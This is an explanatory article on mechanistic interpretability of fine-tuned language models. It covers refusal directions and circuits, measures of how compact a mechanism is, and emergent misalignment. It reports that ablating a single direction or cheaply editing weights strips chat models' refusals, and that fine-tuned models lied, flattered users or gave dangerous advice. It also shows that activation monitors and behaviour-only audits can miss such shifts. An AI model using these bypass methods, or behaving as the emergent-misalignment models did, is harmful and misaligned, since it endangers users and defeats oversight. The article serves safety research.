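# Why the same fine-tuning objective produces different internal mechanisms in different models

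## What does it mean for two models to do the same thing by different mechanisms?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computation, until the network predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data to produce a particular behaviour, such as answering questions or declining to help with a crime. The fine-tuning objective scores only the model's output, not how the weights produce it, so two models can give the same answers on every test and still compute them differently.

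Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies those computations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and looks at inputs and outputs on a finite test set. From here on, "mechanism" means the internal computation that causes a behaviour. Researchers establish a mechanism by intervening on the computation and checking whether the behaviour changes. Correlation is not enough, because a classifier trained on a model's internal state can often detect harmful prompts from information that the model itself may not use.

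In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, 10. A counting method instead looks for duplicates, since any repeat among ten numbers from 1 to 10 means that another number is missing. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six small networks, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each with different weights and layouts. All 600 variants scored above 96%, so the two kinds of network could not be distinguished by accuracy, but they could be distinguished by their internal states. On a 0-to-1 score of how similar those states were, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting methods.

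Trained models differ in this way too. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands someone a drink, a model should name Mary as the recipient. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work in which GPT-2 models used one set of components to do this and Pythia models of every size used another. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Fine-tuning experiments make this easier because researchers can start from the same model and vary one thing at a time.

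### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

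Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The attention term is a sum over several attention heads. For the current position, each head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on and copies over a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Roughly, attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks transform it and retrieve stored facts.

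Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to the same stream, so the final state is the initial token vector plus the sum of those outputs. Researchers can therefore experiment on individual terms of the sum. In ablation, they delete one component's output and check what behaviour disappears. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run into another, for instance from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one, to test whether that state causes the difference in output.

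A property need not belong to any one component. It can also lie along an activation direction, a vector $\hat r$ of length 1 in the space of the residual stream. The product $\hat r^\top h$ measures how far the state $h$ points along it, and a large value might encode "refuse". Directions can be ablated as well, by the subtraction

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h),$$

which sets the state's component along $\hat r$ to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone.

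### How developers fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce, token by token, answers written by people or by another model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.

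Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The common methods are DPO (direct preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. Neither samples new answers during training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used ORPO to teach refusal, which required a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt, while its SFT runs needed only one answer.

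In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers during training and a reward function $r(x, y)$ scores them. The optimiser maximises the average reward over answers drawn from the current model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Each score is a single number, which carries much less information than a full text to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its original form, runs SFT first and then online reinforcement learning with a reward learned from human preferences.

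Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, giving $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Developers can combine LoRA with any of these losses. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

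### Refusal

Chat models decline harmful requests because developers fine-tuned them to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal mechanism behind these refusals in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. The refusal direction is the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts.

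Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, refusal rates fell and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The direction can also be removed permanently by editing the weights, which cost less than five dollars of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic.

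Some of the 13 models had learned refusal by preference methods and others by plain fine-tuning, so in 2024 it looked as if the training method hardly mattered. But the effect was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. The edited Qwen 72B complied with 78% of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The edited Llama-2 70B complied with 4.4% under its default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation) and 62.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues called the work an existence proof and warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Later papers dispute how general the finding is. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 result in which whole families of directions could each mediate refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports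 distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers carried no warning. The resulting model misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

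How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original rates were 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count.

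Betley and colleagues also trained on two control datasets. One kept the requests but supplied secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the second control contained the same insecure code as the original dataset, the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant who supplies insecure code on request needs no bad intentions, whereas one who slips it in unasked seems to have them.

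The effect replicates in large models but appears inconsistently in smaller open ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it under both random seeds (a seed fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the data). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the teaching control. Training on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the teaching version gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

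That is a problem for anyone who wants to look for the cause inside a small model. Other training data helps. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong advice on health, law or car repair misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, and that rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning also caused misalignment. Nadaf, who traces the effect to a persona structure that exists before fine-tuning, mostly used models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

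### Two models, one hundred refusals

Suppose Model A and Model B refuse the same 100 harmful prompts. A researcher finds the best refusal direction in each model and ablates it. Model A now answers all 100 prompts, while Model B still refuses 85 of them.

This could happen if each model refuses when an internal total exceeds 5. In Model A, the whole total comes from one direction, so ablating it leaves zero. In Model B, five directions each supply a fifth, so ablating one leaves 80% of the total. That falls below 5 only if the original total was under 6.25, as it was for 15 prompts. Counting refusals before the ablation would not have distinguished the two models.

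Model A's mechanism is compact, so a researcher can switch it off by removing a few components or directions. Model B's mechanism is diffuse and survives such removals because many components or directions each contribute to the behaviour. The comparison is fair only if the researcher ablates each model's own direction, because Model A's direction might have no effect in Model B even if Model B's mechanism were just as compact. If the behaviour survives, the search may also have missed the right direction.

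Many of the 2024 chat models resemble Model A. At the other end, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to refuse in redundant ways. Ablating all ten directions found during training raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. Researchers don't yet know what determines where an ordinary fine-tune ends up between these extremes. Interventions require access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and how far it applies to the largest commercial systems is mostly unknown.

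### What depends on the answer

Google has added probes, small classifiers that flag misuse from a model's activations, to production deployments of Gemini (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so it can become less accurate when fine-tuning changes them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Accuracy dropped sharply in 43 to 54% of test cases after LoRA-type fine-tuning, but in only 1 to 3% after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Across all updates, it dropped sharply in about 8% of cases for refusal probes and 57% for probes that detect private information.

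This is weaker evidence of changed mechanisms than it may seem, because retrained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had mostly moved rather than vanished. Probes can even carry over between separately trained models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) gives every model the same coordinates by describing each internal state by its distances to a few hundred shared example prompts. Probes transferred this way kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance performance, though some transfers failed even where the target model clearly held the information. Even when probes transfer well, two models may use similarly arranged information differently, and a probe would not detect that difference.

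Edits depend more directly on the mechanism. The low-compute weight edit that stops a model like Model A from refusing would leave Model B's refusals mostly intact, and a developer's small repair to Model A's refusals could also fail on Model B, because the two models refuse by different mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues found that how reliably they could steer refusal varied with the architecture across three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

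Audits that test only behavior can also miss differences between models. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on Betley's secure code and on the teaching version of the insecure code. Both kinds of model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so an auditor using only these questions would have passed both. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the questions in text about preparing class materials, the models trained on secure code stayed near zero, but those trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. With the same teaching data and wrapper, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

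## How is compactness measured, and when do the measures disagree?

Model A in the example above was compact because ablating one activation direction stopped its refusals. Researchers also call a mechanism sparse or localised when fine-tuning changes few weights, or when removing a few attention heads disables the behaviour. A model can meet one of these criteria but not another, so two papers can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

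### Weights, components and directions

The number of changed weights is the easiest of these measures to compute and the least informative about the mechanism. A LoRA update to a single early layer alters the residual stream that every later layer reads, so hundreds of heads whose weights did not change may take part in the new behaviour. Conversely, Arditi and colleagues' permanent edit removes only one direction but changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

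Heads and directions come apart because the residual stream is a sum. If $a_i$ is the output of component $i$ and $h_0$ is the initial token vector, the final state's position along a direction is

$$\hat r^\top h = \hat r^\top h_0 + \sum_i \hat r^\top a_i.$$

Suppose 20 heads each contribute 0.5 along one direction, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5. Ablating the direction takes the total from 10 to zero. Removing one head takes it only to 9.5, and the model keeps refusing until ten heads are gone. Conversely, a head's output often has 128 dimensions, so a single head could write one direction for fraud, another for weapons and so on. Removing that head would stop every kind of refusal, while ablating one of its directions would stop only one kind.

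How concentrated a behaviour is in a few attention heads seems to depend on the behaviour and on the test. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) measured how strongly each head in three models writes along the directions for refusing when the model lacks the knowledge and for refusing harmful requests. Most heads contributed little to either, and a small subset contributed a lot. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked heads by a similar projection, silenced the top ones, and reported that this was enough to bypass a model's safety training. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, looks much less concentrated in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), where the top ten heads accounted for only 1.6 to 4.4% of the causal effect measured for full layers.

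### Counting heads

One way to put a number on this is to remove heads one after another, most important first, and record how many must go before 80% of the behaviour is lost. If $B(k)$ is the refusal rate after removing the top $k$ heads, then

$$k_{80} = \min\{k : B(k) \le 0.2\,B(0)\}.$$

For a model that refuses 100 of 100 harmful prompts, $k_{80}$ is the first $k$ at which it refuses 20 or fewer. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and most studies instead report the loss after removing a fixed number of heads.

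The answer depends on the ranking. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score, due to Zhou and colleagues (2024), that averages the drop in refusal probability over $N$ harmful prompts when head $a$ alone is removed:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\bigl(0,\; P(\text{refuse}\mid x) - P(\text{refuse}\mid x, a\text{ removed})\bigr).$$

A greedy search then builds a set of heads, adding at each step the head that raises the combined score most. This can still miss heads that substitute for each other. If either of two heads is enough to trigger refusal, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero and the search won't start with either if another head scores higher.

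A count of heads also needs a control, since removing enough heads of any kind will break a model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removed 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 heads and so on up to all of them, and compared the resulting curve with those from five random orderings. The random sets matched the chosen sets in size but not in how their heads were spread across layers. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used a stricter control that drew the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Xu also removed all heads in those layers to find the largest possible effect.

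Even with controls, results for a well-studied behaviour differ widely. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In every model tested, Xu found a set of three to six heads that was necessary for this, though the three largest models scored only 1.0 to 4.8% on the synthetic test before any removal, so there was little behaviour to lose. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the behaviour by only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large, because other heads compensated. Removing 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B reduced it by 97.1%.

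Part of the discrepancy may come from how each study removed heads. Xu set each head's output to zero, whereas *The Communication Map of a Transformer* replaced it with the head's average output. Zeroing is more disruptive because later layers may rely on that average even when it carries no information about the current prompt. The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested 57 heads implicated in sycophancy in Llama-3.1-70B, about 1% of the total, and found that replacing their outputs with averages had no effect distinguishable from a random control. In its tests at the 70-billion-parameter scale, zeroing the full set of implicated heads moved the result by 61 percentage points.

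Heads also have several functions at once. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore treats patching and ablation as tests of different things. Patching can show that a head carries the user's stated opinion. Ablation removes that opinion along with everything else the head contributes, so it shows whether deleting the head is a practical way to reduce sycophancy.

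### Counting directions

To count directions, researchers usually start from a matrix with one row per harmful prompt. Each row is the model's internal state on that prompt minus its average state on harmless prompts, so the average row is the refusal direction. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of this matrix $M$ measure how much the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Stable rank compares the total squared extent with the largest single part:

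$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Singular values of (10, 1, 1, 1) give a stable rank of $(100+1+1+1)/100 = 1.03$, so the rows are nearly parallel. Values of (5, 5, 5, 5) give $100/25 = 4$, meaning four equally strong directions. Ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because it counts every direction with a nonzero singular value, however small.

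The participation ratio uses the same squared values, $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$, but weighs all of them against each other:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Some papers give the same name to a version based on entropy. Xu, for example, converts the $\lambda_i$ to shares $p_i$ that sum to 1 and calculates $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. The three measures agree on simple cases and can differ by a factor of ten when a strong direction comes with a long tail of weak ones:

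| Singular values | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, followed by one hundred 1s | 2 | 3.96 | 20 |

The last matrix is fairly compact by stable rank but diffuse by the entropy version. The meaning of the numbers also depends on the matrix. Xu applied the entropy version to the outputs of single heads, where a value near 1 means the head's output is the same whatever the text, and a high value means it depends on the content.

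Stable rank also depends on how the data are centred. Suppose every harmful prompt shifts the state by a large common amount, plus a small amount that depends on its topic. Stable rank is near 1 when the shifts are measured from the harmless average, because the common shift dominates. Subtracting the average over harmful prompts instead removes the common shift, so stable rank reflects only how varied the topics were.

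None of these measures involves intervening on the model, so a direction can raise stable rank without playing any part in refusal. There is still some evidence that stable rank tracks causal compactness. In experiments that varied how refusals begin, Labunets (2026), *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that refusals were harder to remove by ablating a single direction when stable rank was higher. But the study covered only one model, with a billion parameters.

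### A gate and its amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives the most detailed demonstration that the measures can disagree within one model. Frank looked for the components that turn recognition of a sensitive subject into a refusal, using harmful requests and topics politically censored in China. The main analyses applied four methods to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 sensitive prompts, each paired with a closely matched control.

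Output attribution measures how much each head directly favours refusal words over the words that would begin a normal answer. It projects the head's output onto the difference between the vectors for those words and compares the sensitive prompt with its control, without intervening on the model. Among Qwen's 1,152 heads, the highest-scoring were deep in the network, and head 17 of layer 17 ranked 292nd.

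For the directional intervention, Frank weakened a fixed "sensitive subject" direction inside one head at a time and measured how much more likely the model became to give the control prompt's answer to the sensitive prompt. In a first set of 24 prompt pairs, heads in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects. Weakening the direction in the strongest head closed 8.8% of the gap between the two prompts, while the layer-17 head ranked sixth at 1.8%.

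Activation interchange swaps a head's activations between the paired prompts. Let $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(c)$ be the average negative log-probability of the control's answer after the sensitive and the control prompt. Frank defined

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, a \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, a \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)},$$

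with each difference averaged over the prompt pairs. Necessity is the share of the gap that closes when head $a$ receives its activation from the control run, and sufficiency is the share that opens up in the reverse swap. The layer-17 head had the strongest combination of the two, 1.13% and 0.34%. Those are small effects, but none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data matched them. Frank calls this head a gate, meaning that it helps start the refusal without carrying much of it.

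The last method was a knockout test, in which Frank zeroed the gate and repeated the output attribution for six later heads, the suspected amplifiers. Five contributed less to refusal than before, and one contributed more. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate suppressed later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

| Model | Gate (layer, head) | Necessity / sufficiency | Top head under directional intervention, with gain in log-probability per token | Later heads weakened by the knockout |
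|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17, 17 | 1.13% / 0.34% | 22, 7 (0.137) | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13, 7 | 3.37% / 3.31% | 13, 7 (1.422) | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13, 2 | 8.45% / 1.34% | 13, 2 (1.015) | 2 of 3 |

The experiments do not fully support the term "gate". In Qwen, Frank ran the interchange test only on the ten heads that had scored highest under directional intervention, so one of the other 1,142 heads might have a stronger trigger effect. MLP blocks supplied about 23% of the direct attribution in the varied prompt set and about 61% on single-topic prompts, and the study did not break down the MLP contribution further.

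More importantly, removing the gate hardly affects what the models write. Human raters judged 33 of Phi's answers to harmful requests under each of six conditions:

| Heads removed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Top ten heads across layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads across layers | 14 |

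With so few answers, the result for the gate alone is compatible with anything from a 15-point fall in refusals to an 8-point rise. The cross-layer results are clear. Intervening on ten of Phi's 768 heads removed 76% of the refusals, just short of the 80% cut, while intervening on a larger group chosen differently removed only 58%. By this count, refusal in Phi is fairly compact, though it does not depend on a single head or layer. In Gemma, intervening on all the identified groups of heads changed refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, so the internal effects in the table above did not carry over to the text.

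Adding the gate's signal can have a much larger effect than removing it. Frank taught the models a substitution cipher and sent them harmful requests in code. Phi treated these requests as puzzles and never refused them. When Frank inserted the gate's activation from the uncoded version of each request, an automated check counted 58 refusals out of 120. The same experiment in Qwen produced none, even with ten heads, and no human checked either count.

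Redundancy can explain why inserting and removing a component give different results. If either of two heads can trigger refusal, inserting one is enough to cause it and removing one does nothing. If refusal requires both heads, removing one stops it, but inserting only one has no effect. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) found a pattern consistent with redundancy in six models. In five of them, copying the output of harm-detecting heads from a harmful run into a neutral one reproduced 39 to 71% of the difference in the later refusal heads, while replacing that output in a harmful run with its neutral version removed only 20 to 35%. In the sixth, a Llama 3 model, copying reproduced 18.2% of the difference and replacement removed 0.7%, so a researcher who tested only by removal would conclude that its detection heads were irrelevant.

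### How many refusal directions are there?

Arditi and colleagues found their single direction by subtracting averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal L_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal L_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}.$$

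The ablation term rewards a direction whose removal makes the model answer harmful prompts. The addition term rewards a direction that makes the model refuse harmless prompts when added, and the retain term penalises any change that ablation makes to answers to harmless prompts. Ablating the resulting directions had smaller side effects than ablating the difference in averages. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 70.8% without intervention, 67.9% after ablating the optimised direction and 63.3% after ablating the difference in averages.

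Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at once, requiring every mixture of them with non-negative weights to work as a refusal direction. They call such a region a concept cone:

$$\mathcal R_N = \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Bigr\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

They found cones with more than one dimension, and so infinitely many refusal directions.

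This contradicts the idea that refusal has a unique direction, but it does not make refusal diffuse, because ablating any single direction in the cone is supposed to stop refusals. Two perpendicular directions can both have this effect. For example, suppose a model refuses when a total exceeds 5, and two directions contribute 4 each. Ablating either one lowers the total from 8 to 4, so the model stops refusing.

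Perpendicular directions can also affect each other, because ablating one in an early layer changes what later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unchanged across layers. They still found several directions that met it, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are. But optimisation can find any vector that produces the desired behaviour, and the model may not ordinarily use that vector.

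*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated directions for 11 categories of reasons for refusing, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories range from hate speech and crime to requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities, or assume it has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

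These distinct directions had similar effects when used for steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal state. At the main strength tested in Gemma, every direction produced refusal on 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, so weaker steering provides better evidence. At lower strengths, the directions followed broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, although refusal rose more slowly for some non-safety categories. The style of refusal did vary by direction. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

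Ablation separated the directions more clearly. On a pool of harmful prompts from all categories, ablating any single category's direction turned at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals into answers. In Qwen-7B, the share ranged from 0.9% to 73.5% depending on the category. Ablating a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories worked much better, removing 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 87.1% in Qwen and 69.5% in Llama-3-8B. Since the mixed direction is still one direction, this result fits the single-direction account better than the end of the paper's title, "than a Single Direction", suggests.

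A geometric example shows how both findings can hold. Take 11 directions of equal length with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. Their average has a cosine of $\sqrt{6/11} \approx 0.74$ with each of them, so it captures much of what they share. Their stable rank is only $11/6 \approx 1.83$, even though every pair is 60 degrees apart. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a similar structure using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A core set of features recurred across categories, and others were specific to a style or subject. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* likewise separates a component common to both kinds of refusal from components specific to each.

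The most defensible reading is that one direction, calculated from sufficiently varied prompts, can switch off most refusals in these models, while several others influence when and how the models refuse. To show that one fine-tuned model has more refusal directions than another, researchers therefore need to use the same prompts, search method and intervention on both.

### When noise looks like a difference between models

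Many studies describe a mechanism as a circuit, a small set of components and the connections (edges) between them that reproduces a behaviour. Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges found in both divided by the number found in either. If two circuits each have 100 edges and share 73, the overlap is $73/127 \approx 0.57$. Repeating the search within one model can also give a low overlap, so a low overlap between two fine-tuned models does not prove that their mechanisms differ.

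*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B twice, each time drawing a fresh sample of example prompts from the same pools. The edge overlap between the two circuits was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, even though the model had not changed. Averaging the features at each layer gave steering vectors that had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 between samples and changed behaviour by nearly the same amount. The individual features varied with the sample, but their average direction stayed nearly the same. An overlap of 0.6 between two different fine-tunes, measured this way, would therefore not be evidence that their mechanisms differ.

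An overlap score also can't be interpreted without knowing what overlap to expect by chance. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), repeated searches of one checkpoint gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 produced by random selection from the same candidates. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the median overlap between seeds on one task was only 0.53, but that was 205 times the value expected by chance, and 93% of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger one.

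The instability has limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran 330 searches on a small GPT-2 model under varied settings, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges ever appeared. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reruns the search many times, deleting random examples each time, and keeps only the components that appear consistently. If each run deletes 90% of the examples and a component must appear with a probability above 95% to be kept, the decision to include it provably stays the same under any five additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, up to a chosen statistical confidence.

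Circuits with consistently different edges may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using rare tokens in some conditions and common tokens in others. The circuits looked specialised by token frequency, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that demonstrably relied on different components. The same tests found a functional difference in these transformers, so the negative result for Pythia is not simply due to insensitive tests.

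The opposite error is to find one circuit where a model has several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched Llama-3.1-8B for a single circuit. This circuit reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box task, as good as circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit was useless on the box task, and the box circuit reproduced only 12% of the performance on addition. The search had merged two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the merged circuit's scores alone.

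The same can happen within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on that position but 27% on the eighth. Edge overlap predicted transfer only weakly, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction and 0.45 for neither. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, and searches for circuits separately for each template. Two studies of refusal may therefore find different circuits in the same model if one uses short,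 blunt requests and the other uses long role-play scenarios.

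## Why does the objective not settle the mechanism?

Some reported differences between mechanisms are measurement noise, but real differences can also arise because the fine-tuning loss depends only on the model's outputs, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, tends to stop at a solution near its starting point. Which solutions are nearby depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

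The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the training examples. The weights $\theta$ affect it only through the probabilities of the training answers, so two models that give those answers the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. Preference losses and rewards also depend only on outputs. Developers often add a penalty for large weights or for drifting from the original model, which narrows the range of possible mechanisms but still doesn't specify one.

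The loss also does not determine what the model does on prompts outside the training set. Two models fine-tuned on bad medical advice could answer every medical question the same way while only one of them also gives bad financial advice. Behavior outside the training set is tied to the mechanism, since the computation that produces the medical answers may also run on other prompts.

### A lookup table and a shared rule

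Some differences in weights are trivial. For example, reordering the hidden units of an MLP block, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, changes only the weights. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) analyses a case where the difference matters. The task is addition modulo $p$, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$, so 4 + 3 gives 2 when $p = 5$. The model should give the correct answer the highest probability and divide the remaining probability equally among the other answers.

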